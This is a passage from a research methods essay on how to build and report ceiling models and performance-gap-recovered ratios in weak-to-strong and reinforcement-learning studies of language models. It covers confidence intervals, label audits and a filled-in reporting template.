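The best-known use of coverage as a ceiling is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, and that the original model's abilities limited what the trained model could solve.

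They then subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the untrained model's pass@256, which they used as an upper bound. The difference ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points across six training algorithms, a result they describe as "far from optimal". To close that gap, a trained model would have to solve on its first attempt every problem that the untrained model solved at least once in 256 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the gap would have been at least as large, and probably larger, even with the same training. The small spread between the algorithms is more informative, because all six are measured against the same upper bound.

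Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the untrained model had solved, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. On AIME, five of six did, excluding one ambiguous case. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports their conclusion for short training runs. It tested 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

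Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates the ability of untrained models because it counts correct answers reached through bad reasoning. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one response had both a correct answer and correct reasoning. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version at every number of samples up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on an imperfect verifier. If the judge sometimes accepted bad reasoning, that probably helped the untrained model and makes the trained model's lead more convincing, but if it rejected valid but untidy reasoning, the trained model had an unfair advantage.

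Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a direct counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary training failed because the model never earned the all-or-nothing reward. The team first rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of puzzles, then improved suddenly and reached 100%.

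Zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't prove the untrained model could never have solved a puzzle. But if its pass@128 had limited what training could achieve, the trained model would have scored 0%. Coverage is an exact limit for a selector because a selector can't change the answers. Training changes how likely each answer is, so the untrained model's coverage doesn't limit the trained model in the same way.

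Coverage often falls during training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that more problems dropped out of reach than came into it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve some of the time. A model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives, which can put other problems out of reach. Averaged over two benchmarks, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

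The falling total also hid some gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. A few such cases would appear by chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 256. Stronger evidence comes from a run that trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. On difficult benchmarks, it raised pass@256 above the untrained model's.

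A method based on this idea matched or slightly beat the untrained model's pass@256 on three benchmarks and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems out of 30. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the untrained model solved but the trained model did not, because a single score combines those losses with the gains.

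## How to build and report a ceiling

Researchers need to decide what a ceiling is for before they build it. A ceiling model meant to measure the damage done by bad labels should differ from the student only in its labels. One meant to estimate headroom should get every correct label available and the best training the researchers know. These aims conflict, so one ceiling may not serve both.

### The recipe

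A short recipe lets readers judge what a ceiling means.

| What to record | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Who or what produced the labels, and roughly how many are wrong | Mistaking label errors for the limit of the model |
| How many settings the researchers tried for the ceiling and for the method | A neglected ceiling that inflates every performance gap recovered (PGR) |
| Any information the ceiling had and the method lacked | Mistaking the value of extra information for better judgement |
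| When training stopped, for the method and for the ceiling | Comparing one model's best point with another's last |
| Every use of the test answers, including to choose prompts, thresholds or saved versions | Crediting a method with an oracle's help |

Tuning effort is easy to report as a number. Le and colleagues tried three strengths for the penalty that keeps a student's activations close to the original model's, then used the best one throughout. They describe no similar search for their ceilings. Students trained with the penalty scored an average of 0.11 points above their ceilings when tested on the dataset they had trained on. The penalty might therefore have raised the ceilings too, and training a ceiling with it would have shown whether it did.

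### Raw scores and the error of a PGR

The results should begin with the floor, method and ceiling scores, each with its standard error, and the number of test questions. If a paper reports only a PGR, readers can't recover the scores it was calculated from.

The delta method estimates the error of a PGR from how much it changes when each score changes slightly. Let *D* be the ceiling minus the floor, and *P* the PGR. Raising the method's score by one point raises *P* by 1/*D*. Raising the ceiling by one point lowers it by about *P*/*D*, and raising the floor lowers it by about (1 − *P*)/*D*. If the three scores have independent errors with the same standard error *s*, then

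$$\text{SE}(P) \approx \frac{s}{D}\sqrt{1 + P^2 + (1-P)^2}.$$

Suppose the floor is 70, the method scores 73 and the ceiling is 74, each with a standard error of 1. The PGR is 0.75, and its standard error is about 0.32. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 1.37. Treating the floor and ceiling as exact would understate the standard error as 0.25.

These scores can't even establish that the method recovered more than half the gap between floor and ceiling. The midpoint is 72, and the method beats it by one point, with a standard error of 1.2 on that difference.

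### Fieller intervals

The delta method becomes unreliable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends Fieller's method, which tests each possible value of the PGR and keeps those that fit the data. Let *N* be the method minus the floor. If *P* is the true PGR, then *N* − *PD* should be close to zero, so the 95% interval contains every *P* for which

$$(N - PD)^2 \le 1.96^2\left[\text{Var}(N) - 2P\,\text{Cov}(N,D) + P^2\,\text{Var}(D)\right].$$

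In the example, *N* is 3 and *D* is 4. Each has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because both subtract the same floor. The interval runs from 0.08 to 1.88. It extends much further above the estimate of 0.75 than below it because the true gap may be well under four points, which would make the PGR much larger.

Franz considers the delta method safe for a 95% interval if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. Here the ratio is 1.41/4, or 0.35, so the example just fails this test. With scores of 70, 71.5 and 72, the PGR would still be 0.75, but Fieller's method would not rule out any value. Franz explains that any procedure that always gives a finite interval for a ratio can be badly wrong in such cases.

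### The paired bootstrap

The calculations so far assume independent errors, but the three models usually answer the same test questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all three scores together, so the differences between them vary less. If each pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the PGR would fall from 0.32 to 0.23, and the Fieller interval would narrow to 0.32–1.34.

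The paired bootstrap takes this into account without a formula for the correlation:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, putting each one back, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Keep all three models' results for each question together, and calculate a PGR from the sample.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of PGRs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but allows it for more complicated estimates, such as a PGR. He also shows that on one reading test, ignoring which questions shared a passage made the standard error three times too small. When questions are grouped like this, a bootstrap should draw whole groups.

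The bootstrap can still fail when the gap in the denominator is close to zero. Franz's *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found that the bootstrap became reliable at smaller sample sizes than the delta method, but in its simulations both failed when the denominator was not clearly different from zero. Franz recommends either Fieller's method or a special bootstrap that resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio.

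Resampling questions also doesn't show how much the scores would change if the researchers retrained the models. To include that variation, they need to train each model several times and resample the training runs as well.

### When to withhold the ratio

A simple rule is to report a PGR only if the gap between floor and ceiling is at least three times its standard error. Le and colleagues tested 12 combinations of dataset and model family. If the standard error includes only the variation between their three training runs, this rule would exclude the PGR for four combinations, all with a gap under one point. Including the uncertainty from the limited number of test pairs would exclude more.

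Drug trials face the same problem when they compare a new drug with both a placebo and an established drug. *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design* (Scharpenberg and Brannath, 2023) explains that if the established drug fails in a trial, even an ineffective new drug can appear no worse than it. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* therefore requires the established drug to beat the placebo by more than the shortfall allowed for the new one. AI experiments can use the same condition. If "matching the ceiling" means scoring within two points of it, the ceiling has to beat the floor by more than two points, or the floor would match it too.

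Before testing the method, researchers should choose a rule for when to report a ratio. Franz warns that reporting ratios only when their intervals are finite can make those intervals less reliable than their stated 95%. Researchers can use a pilot run of the floor and ceiling to find which tasks have a wide enough gap, and report raw scores for the rest.

Averaging PGRs over several tasks can mislead, because the average of separate ratios can be biased and very variable, as Franz shows. Suppose a method gains 5 points of a possible 10 on one task, and 2 points on another where the ceiling is only 1 point above the floor. The PGRs are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 7/11, or 0.64, which is much less sensitive to the second task's small gap.

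### More than one reference

The most important reference is a ceiling tuned as thoroughly as the method. If the researchers tried 12 settings for the method, they should try 12 for the ceiling. If the method includes an ensemble, extra training text or a new penalty, they should also train a ceiling with the same addition. Reporting the ceiling with and without the addition shows whether it helps specifically with weak labels or improves training in general.

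Researchers can train a second ceiling on labels from different annotators to measure how much the result depends on whose labels they chose. Similarly, when the training and test data come from different datasets, they can separate the loss due to transfer from the loss due to weak labels, as Le and colleagues did.

A control run with uninformative supervision shows how much of the gain would appear without informative labels. The control can use a random reward in reinforcement learning, or weak labels shuffled between questions in ordinary fine-tuning. The strong model's score without any training is also worth reporting, since it may already beat the weak supervisor.

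Some tasks also allow a bound that doesn't depend on a training run. For a method that selects among candidate answers, the bound is coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. For a test set with label errors, it is the score a perfect model would get against the flawed labels. Researchers can estimate that score by relabelling part of the test set.

### Relabelling the ceiling's errors

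Suppose a ceiling model scores 74% on a test of 2,000 yes-or-no questions, so it disagrees with the answer key on 520. The researchers draw 100 of these at random and ask two experts to answer them, without showing them the key or the model's answers. Judging by the experts' answers, the key is wrong on 35.

Wrong keys then account for about 9.1 of the 26 missing points (35%), and the model's own mistakes account for the other 16.9. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the points lost to wrong keys is roughly 6.7 to 11.5.

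The key may also be wrong on questions where the model agrees with it. The researchers draw another 100 questions from that group, and the experts find three wrong keys, which scales up to 2.2% of the test. The two samples together give this estimate for the whole test:

| | Key is right | Key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the key | 71.8% | 2.2% |
| Model disagrees with the key | 16.9% | 9.1% |

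The model is actually correct on 71.8% + 9.1% = 80.9% of the questions. A perfect model would score 71.8% + 16.9% = 88.7% against the existing key, so the model can gain at most 14.7 points on this test rather than 26.

The second sample also helps detect mistakes that the ceiling model has learned from its annotators. The key is wrong on 11.3% of questions and the model on 19.1%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2.2% of questions, which matches the audit. A much higher rate in the audit would suggest that the model had learned the annotators' mistakes. Three wrong keys are too few to draw a firm conclusion, so a study that depends on this point needs a larger second sample.

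Checking only the questions on which the ceiling was marked wrong would bias the corrections, because they could raise the ceiling's score but never lower it. Researchers who want a corrected benchmark should check a random sample of the whole test and rescore every model on that sample.

The experts also need a way to mark a question as unanswerable. Lin and colleagues found 188 questions in their finance benchmark that all 17 models got wrong. Of these, 141 lacked a passage, table or image needed to answer them. On 41 questions, every model chose the same wrong option, so the answer key for those is worth rechecking.

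### Does closing the gap predict anything else?

A method can close much of the gap on one test and achieve little on others. In Anthropic's August project, Chen and colleagues had three teams of AI agents reduce a small model's compliance with disguised harmful requests, with each team optimising for a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On three benchmarks that their teams had not used, the winning methods changed the score by an average of no more than 0.03 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

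Le and colleagues tested whether their reward models could choose the best of four responses, which is closer to how developers use reward models. The table shows results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on choosing responses from UltraFeedback, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Training method | PGR on HelpSteer3 | Best response chosen on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
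| Ordinary weak-to-strong training | 0.32 | 45.2% |
| Confidence loss | −0.40 | 47.1% |
| Penalty on changed activations | 0.67 | 48.9% |

The method with a negative PGR chose better responses on new data than ordinary training did. The method with the highest PGR was the best of the three, but three methods are too few to show how reliable PGR is. A larger study could rank methods by PGR and check whether the ranking holds on another dataset, on a larger model and when people judge the outputs.

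For the human check, people can compare responses from the method and the floor without knowing which is which. With 200 independent comparisons, a preference rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a large improvement but not a gain of one or two points.

### What published guidance covers

Miller gives good advice on the statistics of ordinary scores, though he does not discuss ceilings or ratios such as PGR. He recommends reporting standard errors, analysing differences question by question, and calculating in advance how many questions an experiment needs. In his example, detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 970 questions. On the same assumptions, detecting a one-point difference takes about 8,700. When the ceiling is four points above the floor, one point is a PGR difference of 0.25, which means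 many studies can't reliably distinguish a method with a PGR of 0.50 from one with 0.75.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) includes a conference checklist under which authors should explain what their error bars measure, such as variation between training runs or test samples, and avoid symmetric error bars for asymmetric distributions when the bars would extend to impossible values. PGR has no fixed limits, but the Fieller interval above shows why symmetric error bars can mislead for PGR too.

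*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, gives detailed rules for human baselines. Reports should state how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A report without a human baseline should explain why and give another reference point. These rules would also help readers interpret human ceilings, especially ones borrowed from other studies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with STREAM and found that many of the recommended details appeared only inconsistently and a few didn't appear in any report.

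*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks researchers to explain why their ground truth is valid, how they checked their judges and how they kept test data separate. It also asks them to pilot the evaluation and calibrate its baselines. Answering these questions for a ceiling would expose bad labels and misuse of test data. But neither these items nor STREAM's rules for human baselines cover whether the researchers tuned the reference model as hard as they tuned the method.

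### What a small study should do first

Reporting the recipe, raw scores and standard errors takes almost no work. The paired bootstrap needs no new model runs if the researchers saved every answer. Tuning the ceiling takes more computing time. If each training run takes two hours, trying 12 settings takes a day on one machine.

If two experts each relabel the same 200 questions at five minutes per question, the work takes about 33 hours in total. It would cost $5,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. A second set of training labels can be much more expensive. If experts must write the labels, 5,000 of them at five minutes each take more than 400 hours.

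A small study should prioritize tuning the ceiling, because readers can't correct for a badly trained one afterwards. The next priorities are to add a useless-supervision control and to have experts check about 50 of the ceiling's apparent errors. If the experts find no wrong answer keys among those 50, wrong keys probably explain less than 6% of the apparent errors. A second label source can wait. More precise label-error estimates can also wait if the researchers publish the test questions and every model's answers, because others can then relabel the questions.

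### A filled-in reporting template

In this invented experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learns to detect whether a summary contradicts its source, using labels from a 1-billion-parameter model.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the ceiling | To measure the loss from replacing human labels with the small model's labels |
| Test set | 2,000 yes-or-no questions, each about a different document |
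| Label source | One trained annotator per summary |
| Estimated label errors | 7.6%. Two experts found 30 wrong labels among 100 of the ceiling's apparent errors and 2 among 100 of its apparent successes |
| Floor | Small model trained on human labels: 68.0% (standard error 1.1) |
| Method | Large model trained on the small model's labels: 75.0% (1.0) |
| Ceiling | Large model trained on human labels for the same summaries: 80.0% (1.0) |
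| Tuning | 12 settings each for the method and the ceiling. The ceiling scored 77.5% with default settings |
| Extra information | None apart from the human labels |
| Stopping rule | Three passes through the training data for both large models |
| Use of test answers | Final scoring and the label audit only. Separate validation data guided tuning, with weak labels for the method and human labels for the ceiling |
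| Gap between floor and ceiling | 12.0 points, about 11 times its standard error |
| PGR | 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.43–0.74 that covers test questions and three training runs per model |
| Meaning of a PGR of 1 | Matching this large model trained on these annotators' labels |
| Large model without training | 71.0% |
| Useless-supervision control | Large model trained on shuffled weak labels: 51% |
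| Second label source | Large model trained on another team's labels: 78.8% |
| Derived bound | A perfect model would score about 92.4% against the existing labels |
| New data | Summaries from another publisher: floor 65%, method 69%, ceiling 76%, PGR 0.36 |
| Larger models | Not tested |
| Human judgement | Reviewers who didn't know which model gave which answer sided with the method over the small model on 134 of 200 disagreements |
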